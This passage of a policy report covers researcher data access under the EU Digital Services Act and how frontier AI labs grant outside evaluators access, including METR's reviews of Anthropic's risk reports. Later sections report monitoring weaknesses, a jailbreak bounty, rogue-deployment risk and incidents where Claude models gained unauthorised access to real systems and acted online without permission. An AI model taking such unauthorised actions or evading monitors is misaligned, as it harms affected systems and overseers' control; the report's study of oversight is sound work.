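A vetted researcher must study systemic risk, whereas an FOI requester usually doesn't have to give a reason. Scholars are still debating what "systemic risk" means, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access*. The term is broad, and the Commission rejected X's narrow reading of it, according to Digital Watch. But Botero Arcila and colleagues point to valuable work that may fall outside it, such as using social media posts to detect early signs of a pandemic or natural disaster. The right also doesn't apply to smaller platforms, where extremism often thrives.

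A limited purpose does make it easier to justify giving researchers private information about people who never agreed to take part. It would be hard to defend handing over teenagers' viewing histories for any project that interested an academic. A public-interest test could admit the pandemic study and exclude trivial ones, but regulators would have even more to interpret.

Tying eligibility to research organisations has a similar justification. A university can employ data protection staff, maintain secure computers and answer for a researcher's mistakes. Coimisiún na Meán says the definition of a research organisation may include civil society groups that do scientific research to support a public-interest mission. A newsroom like Lighthouse Reports might have to work with academics to qualify, but it could still seek public data on its own under Article 40(12).

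Comparative research is harder because the portal requires a separate application for each company. If the psychologist wanted to compare five video apps, she would have to show five times that she meets all seven conditions, although she could reuse much of the text. She might also get data from only three of the five, on different dates and under different security terms. With a joint application, one regulator could check her affiliation and funding once, and each company could dispute only the parts that concern its own data.

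### Appeals under Irish law

The Act does not set up an EU appeal body for these decisions. Most very large services are established in Ireland, according to *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a briefing by the Irish law firm Matheson. Irish law therefore governs most disputes, even when the researchers and the users they study are elsewhere.

Coimisiún na Meán finds that neither the Act nor the delegated act expressly allows a company to appeal a reasoned request or refuse to comply with it. Matheson thinks a company that believes a researcher is entitled to no data at all may still need to appeal under Ireland's Broadcasting Act, and would have to act quickly. The delegated act preserves the right to go to court before, during or after mediation.

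Researchers whose applications are refused have a weaker remedy. Under section 189 of the Broadcasting Act, in the Law Reform Commission's version, they have 14 days to request a review, and the regulator then appoints an independent person to carry it out. The reviewer must act as soon as practicable but has no fixed deadline, and can only recommend that the regulator confirm its decision or reconsider it. If the reviewer recommends reconsideration, the same regulator makes the new decision.

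## What happened when researchers tried to use platform access?

Researchers have obtained some public data under the Digital Services Act, though it has often arrived late or incomplete. Companies, above all X, caused many of the problems with access to public data. No regulator had approved a request for non-public data by mid-September 2026, almost eleven months after the EU opened its application portal. These requests have mostly stalled before reaching a company.

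### Access by invitation

Before the Act, researchers depended on what companies chose to share. Social Science One, an academic partnership launched in 2018, arranged for Facebook to release data on the web links its users saw and shared. In 2021, after researchers had been using the data for more than a year, Facebook admitted that it had mistakenly left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it could not identify. An Italian academic had noticed the problem because the data did not match a report Facebook had published.

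Meta, Facebook's parent company, then worked with about two dozen prominent academics on studies of the 2020 US election. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Pierri, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) describes an independent analysis that found these studies made Meta's platforms look better at curbing misinformation than they normally were. Meta had temporarily changed its algorithms because of the election, and the studies did not reveal this.

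The project's official observer called this kind of arrangement "independence by permission" and concluded that researchers need laws such as the Digital Services Act. In the version Pierri and colleagues discuss, researchers state their hypotheses and the company tests them. This protects users' privacy because the data never leaves the company, but researchers will struggle to discover anything the company doesn't mention. Company representatives were still proposing this approach in meetings on implementing the Act.

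Companies can also withdraw voluntary access. Boutopoulou (2026) recounts two cases in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*. In 2023, Twitter, now X, ended free academic use of its API, an interface that lets programs request data automatically. In 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts. Losing an API can end a project that depends on collecting thousands of posts a day.

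### Applying for public data

Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act made access to public data a right, but the companies wrote the application forms. *Researcher Access to Platform Data and the DSA* (Correia de Carvalho, 2024) uses a status report from April 2024 to show that many forms added conditions that the Act does not contain. Google accepted only researchers based in the EU, and TikTok only those in the EU or the US. Most companies wanted a detailed description of the study's design, and TikTok also asked for a summary of the literature review.

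YouTube, TikTok, Meta and LinkedIn also required researchers to share their results with them before publication. Some called this a courtesy, while others wanted to check for confidential information or personal data. Checking for personal data is reasonable, but the same requirement gives companies advance warning of every critical finding. Correia de Carvalho thinks the requirement could put undue pressure on researchers. Booking.com and Wikipedia did not require a form, although hotel listings and encyclopedia articles are less sensitive than people's posts.

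The share of applications that companies accept varies widely. Klinger, Ohme and Seiling collected figures TikTok and YouTube disclosed under an EU code of conduct on disinformation, along with waiting times researchers volunteered. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) cites the rate for X from the European Commission's decision to fine the company.

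| Service | Applications accepted | Average wait for a decision |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 34% in the second half of 2024; 76% in the first half of 2025 | 32 days (13 applications) |
| YouTube | 33% in the second half of 2024; 61% in the first half of 2025 | 13 days (3 applications) |
| X | 4.7% | 69 days (17 applications) |

The waiting times are rough estimates because few researchers reported them. The improvement at TikTok and YouTube is large, but neither company disclosed its common reasons for rejection, so it isn't clear whether the companies became more lenient or researchers wrote better applications. Poor applications are a less plausible explanation for X's rate, because at least one group it turned away, Democracy Reporting International, had obtained access from other platforms for the same kind of work.

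Even a successful application may not produce much data. In spring 2025, Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) asked 116 researchers about their experiences. Of the 27 who had applied through a company's access programme, two received all the data they requested, 16 received part of it and nine received none. The regulator recruited respondents through research networks and asked them to share the survey, so these rates are not reliable for researchers as a whole. But they fit other complaints about quality. Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi, writing for DSA Observatory, call TikTok's research API "mysteriously incomplete and buggy".

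Some researchers have tried applying together. In October 2025 the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, the Mozilla Foundation and a research project called the DSA 40 Data Access Collaboratory asked six large platforms to send a coalition of more than 20 research organisations regular lists of the most-viewed content in each EU country. The lists would reveal little about individual users, so the request is harder to refuse on privacy grounds.

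### Two lawsuits against X

Democracy Reporting International (DRI) is a Berlin non-profit that studies online debate around elections. Before Germany's federal election in February 2025, it asked X for figures on the reach, likes and shares of public posts. X refused, and DRI took X to court together with the Society for Civil Rights (GFF), a German group that brings lawsuits to establish precedents.

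According to GFF's *X Prevents Research on Potential Election Interference*, the Berlin Regional Court initially ordered X to provide the data until shortly after the election, because the project would be pointless later. DRI and GFF then asked the court to impose a penalty payment. X objected to the order and asked the court to remove several judges from the case, and one was removed. Meanwhile the election passed and the request expired, so the court only had to decide who should pay the costs.

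DRI lost that decision in May 2025 because the judges thought it had waited too long to seek an urgent order. German courts usually expect applicants to act within a month or two of learning of the problem. But the judges rejected X's main argument, that DRI should have sued in Ireland, where X has its European headquarters. GFF's *Strengthening Research Access to Platform Data Across the EU* (2025) presents that part of the ruling as an important gain for researchers in both universities and civil society.

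For its study of Hungary's election on 12 April 2026, DRI set X strict deadlines and sued as soon as the company refused. This time a different judge at the same court ruled that Germany had no jurisdiction. DRI appealed and won at the Berlin Court of Appeal on 17 February 2026. The appeal court treated X's refusal to provide data as a tort, a civil wrong for which people can sue where the harm occurs, which in this case was Germany. It ordered X to give DRI access to X's API until 30 June, without the usual quotas.

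Alvarado Rincón and colleagues, who work for DRI and GFF, explain that the appeal court also rejected X's other objections. X had argued that only individuals could count as researchers, and that DRI was in any case "an activist organization with political objectives". It had also called DRI's data protection inadequate without identifying a specific flaw.

Elon Musk, who controls X, responded, "We are open sourcing our algorithm. Not sure what more they want," according to The Standard's *German court orders X to grant data access for Hungary election research*. The code could show how X ranks posts in general, but DRI needed usage data to find out which posts about the Hungarian election had reached large audiences and whether networks of fake accounts had helped to spread them.

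A GFF lawyer told Reuters that X cannot appeal and that the court can impose penalty payments if the company disobeys (*German court orders X to grant data access for Hungary election research*, 2026). Hausfeld, the law firm that represented DRI, emphasises in *Data access under the DSA* that researchers based in Germany can now enforce an individual right there. This is an improvement on complaining to the Commission, which does not decide individual cases. It also spares researchers the cost of suing in Ireland, where the losing side can face a large bill.

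The ruling in the researchers' favor doesn't bind other German courts, though they often follow appeal courts in practice. The order came less than eight weeks before the vote, and DRI and GFF's account from early March describes no delivery of data. Urgency is also easy to show before an election, but researchers studying how an app affects teenagers over several years might have to bring an ordinary lawsuit, which would take much longer.

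### The Commission's cases against X, Meta and TikTok

The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025 for failing to give researchers access to public data, and for its misleading blue checkmarks and poor archive of advertisements. It was the first fine under the Act and came two years after the Commission opened its investigation. The decision's finding on X's terms of service may be the useful part for researchers, because other platforms also use contract terms to restrict scraping.

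In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made researchers go through burdensome procedures to request public data from Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, often leaving them with partial or unreliable results. These are accusations, and a company can reply to them before the Commission decides, but they help explain why researchers were dissatisfied even though TikTok accepted 76% of applications.

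The Commission can also settle a case by accepting binding commitments, as it did with the Chinese shopping site AliExpress. In May 2026, the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reviewed its enforcement of access to public data and mentioned those commitments, several open proceedings and the fine on X. Klinger and colleagues doubt that even the Act's fairly strong penalties will be enough against such wealthy companies. X may well have found it cheaper to refuse researchers for two years than to build a system for them.

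### Applications for non-public data

The Irish regulator expected many applications under Article 40(4). In its survey, 103 researchers planned to submit 602 in total within a year of the portal's opening, 448 of them in the first six months. By 19 May 2026, almost seven months after the opening, regulators across the EU had received 49. The gap is striking, even allowing that researchers who answer a survey about data access are unusually keen and that planning an application takes little effort.

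*First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that none of the 49 requests had led to access. Its source, Commission official Victor Alamercery, said national regulators were getting closer to granting it after a difficult start. Four months later, on 16 September, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, told a conference in Hamburg that regulators had still not approved any applications, according to Bruns. She said regulators review applications very closely and go through several rounds with researchers before they even consider approval.

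The dates make this hard to explain as a normal start-up delay. The limit of 80 working days had run out for all 49 applications by about the second week of September, so each should have ended in rejection or withdrawal unless the regulator had extended or missed the deadline.

This also means that the new procedure has hardly tested the companies, because TikTok or Google has nothing to refuse or amend until a regulator sends a reasoned request. The companies lobbied for narrow rules and could still fight the first requests in court, but they did not reject these applications.

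### A rejected TikTok application

Goanta and Iamnitchi, who study how people make money from social media content, described on DSA Observatory how their request for platform access was rejected. They wanted to examine Romania's 2024 presidential election, in which hidden influencer marketing and live streams on TikTok had seemingly given some candidates an unfair boost. The Commission had opened an investigation into TikTok's handling of election risks that December, so the team had good reason to think its topic qualified as a systemic risk.

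The team consisted of two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities. Some of the data it wanted, such as all posts with a certain hashtag or from certain accounts, was public but hard to obtain because of problems with TikTok's API. It also asked for non-public data on how people reshared videos outside the app, the content users had reported, and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules.

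The team applied through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. On 19 February 2026 it received a rejection from Coimisiún na Meán, which decides applications about TikTok. Five of the seven conditions were the problem:

- **Research status:** the team failed to prove it, even though all three members worked full-time at universities, because its documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator.
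- **Independence:** it wrote too little about its freedom from commercial interests.
- **Security:** it did not sufficiently prove that it could keep the data secure and confidential.
- **Necessity:** it did not adequately justify the data it wanted or the periods the data would cover.
- **Publication:** it did not sufficiently explain what it would make public and how this would respect data protection.

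Two of these researchers had taken part in a European Research Council pilot that discussed the procedure in detail. Their security plans followed the standards that had won them research grants. But grant applications are mostly discussed among academics, while a regulator has to make a legal decision that someone may challenge in court. Goanta and Iamnitchi now recommend involving the university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the beginning. Two universities may even need a contract between them on who is liable if the data leaks.

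Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for applying before the Dutch and Irish regulators had issued much of their guidance. They are perhaps too hard on themselves, since the regulators accepted applications before explaining what evidence would satisfy them, and some team had to apply first. A translation could also have fixed the language problem in a few days, while a new application starts another 80-day wait. The objections about security and necessity are more serious, since the team asked for sensitive material about an election.

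### AlgorithmWatch's request on Google AI Overviews

Another early application, from AlgorithmWatch, concerns AI directly. Google's AI Overviews are generated answers that appear above the ordinary search results. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* argues that the overviews could deprive news sites of the visitors they need to survive. The group asked for data on how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google and read the overview.

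Outsiders can measure visits to a newspaper, but only Google can see what all of its users do after a search. Without that data, a newspaper that loses readers can't easily tell whether AI Overviews, a weaker homepage or a change in search ranking caused the loss. The overviews can also be wrong. In September 2025, AlgorithmWatch's staff searched for information about the German government and repeatedly got the answer that Olaf Scholz was still chancellor, months after he had left office.

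That month AlgorithmWatch and a group of media organisations complained about the product to the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. In later tests the group found fewer overviews on political topics. Google may have responded to the complaint or changed the system for another reason. By the time researchers get data about such a product, the version they are studying may no longer exist.

AlgorithmWatch's own announcements describe only a request for vetted access, although there has been some confusion over whether it already has it. It sent the request to the Bundesnetzagentur for an initial assessment before the Irish regulator decides. If Weller was right that regulators had approved nothing by 16 September 2026, AlgorithmWatch was still waiting on that date. It first asked for data, about chatbots and the 2024 European elections, in February 2024, when the procedure should have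 started. The detailed rules took another 20 months.

### Companies, regulators and applicants

X is the clearest case of a platform routinely obstructing access to public data. It rejected more than 95% of applicants, usually after a lengthy exchange, and raised objections in court that the judges found baseless. Whether Meta and TikTok obstructed researchers is less clear. The Commission has accused both of burdensome procedures and poor data, but TikTok, at least, began accepting most applicants.

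Companies can also discourage research by suing or threatening to sue. In meetings with Pierri and colleagues, some platform representatives alluded to legal action against researchers and campaign groups. X had already sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that documents hate speech on the platform, and lost in March 2024. In the Irish survey, 43% of respondents feared legal, personal or safety repercussions from studying very large services.

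Regulators have different reasons for moving slowly. Their first approvals will set precedents, and a mistake could expose private data or give a company an easy win in court. Pierri and colleagues warn that regulators tend to worry about legal liability and risk, and may impose unnecessary restrictions on researchers who already meet the legal standard. Much of the work also falls on one office, Coimisiún na Meán, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services when it published its survey. Caution is sensible for a first request involving children's viewing histories, but harder to justify for anonymous totals, which 45% of respondents expected to request.

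Many applicants were not ready either. Only 39% of respondents had access to a secure research environment. Two-thirds hoped to receive data through an API and a third expected to use a secure environment run by the platform, even though 34% planned to ask for data that directly identified people. The regulator noted that the most secure methods were the least popular. Weak applications also take staff time away from better ones.

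Funding was the most common barrier in the Irish survey, named by 58% of respondents, and only 16% had full funding in place for their planned applications. Researchers have to disclose who is funding their project before they can get access, but funders often want to know that the data is available before they pay, which Klinger and colleagues call a Catch-22. A well-funded university can cover the first few months itself, so the problem probably excludes small groups and junior researchers most often.

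### US visa restrictions

Researchers also face pressure from the US government. In 2023 a House subcommittee subpoenaed the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university programme that studied disinformation, on the theory that its research amounted to censorship. The programme lost its funding and leadership and wound down, according to *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Marco Rubio* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026). Alvarado Rincón and colleagues report that the House Judiciary Committee has also published the names of European disinformation researchers, including some associated with DRI.

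In May 2025 Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, announced visa restrictions on foreign nationals who were "responsible for, or complicit in," censoring Americans. An internal memo gave examples of such conduct, including fining platforms and demanding private user data to check platforms' compliance with content moderation rules. The Digital Services Act gives European officials both powers. That December the State Department told consular staff to check whether applicants for H-1B visas, which technology companies often use to hire foreign staff, had worked on fact-checking, content moderation or online safety.

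The Commission's fine on X prompted the next step. Rubio called it "an attack on all American tech platforms and the American people", although nearly half of the companies with services designated under the Act are not American, as Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, points out. On 23 December Rubio barred five people from the country:

- Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, who had warned Musk in a letter that X could face penalties if it did not curb illegal content;
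- Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate;
- Clare Melford, head of the Global Disinformation Index, which rated the risk of disinformation on news sites;
- Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, a German charity that helps people targeted by online abuse.

Ahmed was already a permanent US resident, and Rubio had declared him deportable four days earlier. A New York court temporarily blocked his detention.

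The US government argues that these people pressured American companies into suppressing lawful speech. Breton held public office when he wrote his letter, and a country can reasonably object if foreign officials threaten companies over what its citizens say. The argument is much weaker for the other four, who could publish research, lobby advertisers or ask a platform to remove a post, but could not force it to comply.

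The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which has about 500 members in 47 countries, sued in March 2026. Researchers founded it in 2022 after Meta demanded that two New York University academics abandon a study of disinformation on its service. The coalition told the court that some members who were not US citizens had narrowed their research, stopped speaking in public or made plans to leave the country. The coalition also suspended its in-person events in the United States. The government replied that the coalition had suffered no injury that would entitle it to sue, according to Law360's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio et al* (2026).

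On 14 July the US District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the policy while the case continues. The judge found that the coalition would probably succeed in showing that the policy violated the First Amendment by burdening speech and association based on viewpoint. The ruling was preliminary, so the government could still win.

Fragomen, an immigration law firm, explains that the suspension covers everyone who works or has worked in the affected fields, not just the coalition's members. But US officials still review most temporary visa applicants' social media. The two sides disagreed about how much of the policy the judge had suspended, and on 4 November the court granted the coalition's request to clarify that the suspension included a disputed paragraph, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*.

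## What access do frontier labs give outsiders by choice?

The EU's procedure for non-public data has been slow to start, so researchers who want inside access to a frontier lab still need an invitation. A few organisations have received deep access, including confidential safety reports and models that the public can't use. Other researchers mostly work with the released product and whatever the lab chooses to publish.

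### Invited evaluators

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, has worked with most of the large American labs. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to internal models, the models' raw reasoning and other non-public information. METR's resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a single month and assesses the risk of a rogue deployment, in which AI agents inside a company operate without its knowledge or permission. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

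xAI was not among the four participants. It also did badly in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academics at Stanford and elsewhere score companies on what they disclose about their models. xAI received 14 points out of 100, while the average was about 40. The index measures public disclosure, not evaluators' access, but it suggests that outsiders have unusually little to go on when they study xAI.

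Labs more often invite outsiders to test a single model shortly before release, and they usually name the testers in the system card, a document they publish with the model. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, it said that the UK's AI Security Institute had received early access and that Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode had independently assessed the model. Even a government institute, which doesn't need a lab's money, needs the lab's consent under a voluntary agreement.

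Anthropic has gone further than the other labs. In October 2026 it brought six METR employees into its offices and gave them company equipment and access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings and Anthropic can't veto them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But Anthropic can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what falls into them. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

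### Access for other researchers

Academics without an invitation can apply for credits, which pay for queries to a lab's public models. In 2025 OpenAI offered up to $1,000 per application, and Anthropic ran a similar programme for safety research. Credits give researchers no more access than paying customers have.

Bug bounties pay people to find flaws. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that would bypass GPT-5's safeguards on ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. OpenAI selected the participants and required them to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and their findings. Keeping a working method of extracting dangerous information secret is sensible, but the agreement also means the public may never learn how many people succeeded.

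Some labs publish data on how people use their chatbots. OpenAI released a study of 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations in September 2025, using software to classify the messages so that no researcher had to read them. Anthropic publishes downloadable figures on the tasks people give Claude. Outsiders can reanalyse those figures, but they can't use the underlying conversations to answer new questions, such as how often Claude gave teenagers bad medical advice.

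Open weights give outsiders the most freedom. A lab that releases a model's parameters gives everyone white-box access, and it can't take back the copies people have downloaded. By the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had all released at least one open-weight model, while Anthropic had released none. But labs usually keep their strongest models closed, so a result on an open model may not hold for the closed models that most worry researchers.

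| Arrangement | Who chooses the researcher | What they can see | For how long | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Lab | Outputs, sometimes the model's reasoning | From under a week to more than 20 working days | Depends on the contract |
| Government testing | Lab and government, by agreement | Models before and after release | Depends on the agreement | Government institute, subject to confidentiality |
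| METR's team at Anthropic | Anthropic | Internal tools and non-public information | Ongoing | METR, but Anthropic can redact some categories |
| Research credits | Lab, from applicants | Public models | Until the credits run out | Researcher |
| Bug bounty | Lab, often from applicants | One model's safeguards | Usually weeks or months | Often the lab, through a non-disclosure agreement |
| Published usage data | Open to all | Totals and categories | Indefinitely | Lab chooses the data; anyone can publish an analysis |
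| Open weights | Open to all | The model's parameters | Indefinitely | Researcher |

### METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. More than 60 pages concern misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The argument consists of eight claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide from testers. Others are that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model misbehaved only in certain contexts. An appendix describes how the company monitors its staff's use of the models.

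METR based its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) solely on the internal version of the report; the public version has redactions. The reviewers call the review "relatively lightweight". METR agreed to do it before Anthropic announced the embedded team, so the reviewers did not have that team's access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing from the company and kept all their conclusions.

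METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right in its main claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. But Jurkovic and colleagues based that view mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave much less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose.

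The reason for the agreement matters more than the agreement. If risk is low because a model can't do much damage, the risk will rise as the company builds more capable models, even if their alignment stays the same. Anthropic's conclusion about July is therefore little reassurance about the following year.

The material that Anthropic withheld from the public also affected METR's judgement, because it included examples that led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since an example of misbehaviour that a monitor missed could help someone evade that monitor. But even a careful reader of the public report would have overestimated the monitoring, and only METR's review could correct that.

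Outsiders can check part of METR's conclusion. The public report outlines Anthropic's argument, so another expert can judge whether the eight claims support the conclusion and whether METR's objections are fair. Outsiders can't judge whether the withheld examples are as bad as METR thought, or confirm that the internal report describes the monitoring accurately. METR didn't confirm this accuracy either, because it had only the report. Its review is an expert opinion on a company's written case, and is most useful where METR found faults that the company had no reason to publicize.

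### More access, less public evidence

METR's access to Anthropic has varied between reviews. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided redacted and unredacted drafts, answered written questions and let METR interview staff. For its March 2026 review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) was shown five passages left out of the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR had less access for its October review of the misalignment section than for either of these.

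Two weeks after that review, METR published a much deeper investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This time it had access to the private Risk Report and extensive other non-public data. It again agreed that the risk from the July models was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

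Readers can see much less of the evidence behind this investigation. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

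The gaps matter because METR thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together. Other scientists could help interpret the evidence, but they can't see it. The October review, by contrast, had shallow access and no redactions. The difference is probably partly due to the subject, since competitors would gain more from details of how a lab speeds up its research than from a critique of its safety argument.

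In September, Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra thinks labs' safety claims are too vague for an auditor simply to verify, so investigators should gather new evidence and let other scientists draw their own conclusions. Labs could then copy each other's safety methods, and outsiders could tell which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to labs.

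Cotra cites METR's August 2026 investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face as an example of what is possible. METR did not publish its prompts or code, but Cotra believes that a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as the investigators. METR had better access for its assessment of AI research at Anthropic, but that assessment falls short of this standard because readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important evidence.

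### The independence of chosen evaluators

A lab that picks its own evaluator can pick a lenient one. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges doubts that many of METR's evaluators would meet the rules for accountants, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

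METR's published work reads like that of an independent evaluator. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how staff used the model. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before automating all of it.

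METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence outside the report, including its own tests of the model. It probably would have disagreed if it had relied only on the report's evidence. METR published both its original review and a later version that accounted for Anthropic's planned corrections, and listed the differences between them. A lab would be unlikely to request any of this for publicity.

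However, METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusions in its reviews. That may be because the risk really was low. The harder test will come when an evaluator working in the developer's offices has to say that a valuable model is too dangerous to use. Nobody knows how either side would behave, and METR's criticism of a staff survey is weak evidence of how they would handle a dispute that could cost the lab billions.

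METR depends on labs more for access than for money. It said in 2025 that it took free model access and computing credits from labs but no payment for evaluations. Losing that access would end much of its work. Under Anthropic's criteria, an independent evaluator should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's embedded team arguably does depend on Anthropic operationally, since it uses the company's equipment and offices. Accenture, which helped build Rotterdam's fraud model, has a different conflict of interest because it sells services based on Claude under a partnership that it and Anthropic announced in December 2025.

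Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison fits the daily work, but a bank can't remove its examiners. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to ongoing access, but the law doesn't require it. The company seems to recognise the problem, because it has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators' funding, access and independence.

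Someone other than management could also choose the reviewer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint company directors, can request an outside review of the August report. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not yet done so. A reviewer chosen by the trust would still need management's cooperation, but would have less reason to please the people under review.

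### Short tests and restrictive terms

Even an independent evaluator can miss a dangerous ability if the test is too short. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators still typically get days rather than weeks, and that their access varies from one evaluation to the next. With more time, they could design tests for a particular model, fix faults and repeat tests that gave surprising results. The extra time would also help the lab, because a rushed evaluator can overestimate a danger.

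Evaluators also often can't verify what a lab tells them about how it trained a model or what its own tests found. Once the lab replaces the model, other researchers can't repeat the evaluation unless they still have access to the old version. A lab could then publicise its best results with little risk of being contradicted.

According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the chief policy officer of Hugging Face, said at an October 2026 conference that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare and that repeating a test may require the model's parameters. A weaker model with better software around it can outperform a stronger one as an agent, so an evaluator who tests only the model may underestimate what customers could do with it.

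Terms of use are a further obstacle for researchers without an invitation. OpenAI's terms in force in 2025 forbade users to bypass its safety measures or try to discover the components of its models. Read literally, they forbid a common kind of safety research, in which someone tries to defeat the safeguards and reports what worked. Labs often tolerate or even reward such work, but a researcher who relies on that tolerance can lose their account halfway through a study. A safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith research, would remove that risk.

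### The labs' reasons for restricting access

Security is the strongest reason, and events in 2026 support it. Anthropic reported in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. An outside partner had built the test environment, and a configuration error connected it to the internet. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August that Claude Mythos 5, also without those safeguards, had taken unauthorised actions online during the institute's testing.

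These incidents justify strict rules about where outsiders run a model without safeguards. They are much weaker evidence about whether outsiders should see documents, since no evaluator leaked a secret. Charnock and colleagues consider such leaks unlikely but possible. They cite research in which outsiders worked out details of a model's architecture from the probabilities it assigned to words, so even partial access to internals can reveal something a lab wants to protect. They think labs can manage most of the risk with temporary accounts, activity logs and rooms where evaluators read documents on site.

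The incidents also strengthen the case for independent scrutiny, because Anthropic's explanation of them changed. The company told Congress in a letter that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later retreated from this claim. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the letter among a critic's complaints and reports that Amodei agreed it could have been handled better. In its August post, Anthropic blamed poor operational security but also two alignment problems, including the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

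User privacy is an equally good reason to withhold conversations, which can contain medical details, company secrets and confessions. But it doesn't explain why a lab withholds its safety tests or a description of its monitoring, because a lab can share these without identifying any user. The published studies by OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that labs could answer many more questions about usage by releasing only totals.

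Competition is harder to assess. A lab that found a cheaper way to train models would lose an advantage if an evaluator published it, and an evaluator who works with several labs could pass on ideas without meaning to. But only the lab and its evaluator know whether a redacted passage was that valuable. Secrecy can also hinder safety work. Cotra often hears from researchers at AI companies who study rivals' reports for practical help with alignment training and monitoring, but find too little detail to be of much use. Labs could reasonably keep training methods secret while publishing far more about their safeguards.

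Staff time is also a constraint, because employees have to set up accounts, answer questions and prepare material. Charnock and colleagues suggest that labs adopt common standards and appoint one person to deal with each evaluator. This would save some of the time now spent negotiating terms.

Preparing for outsiders can also uncover problems that a lab has missed. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts before it reported the three incidents in July. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, its staff found a fourth incident, from January, in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

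## Which laws already require AI labs to open up?

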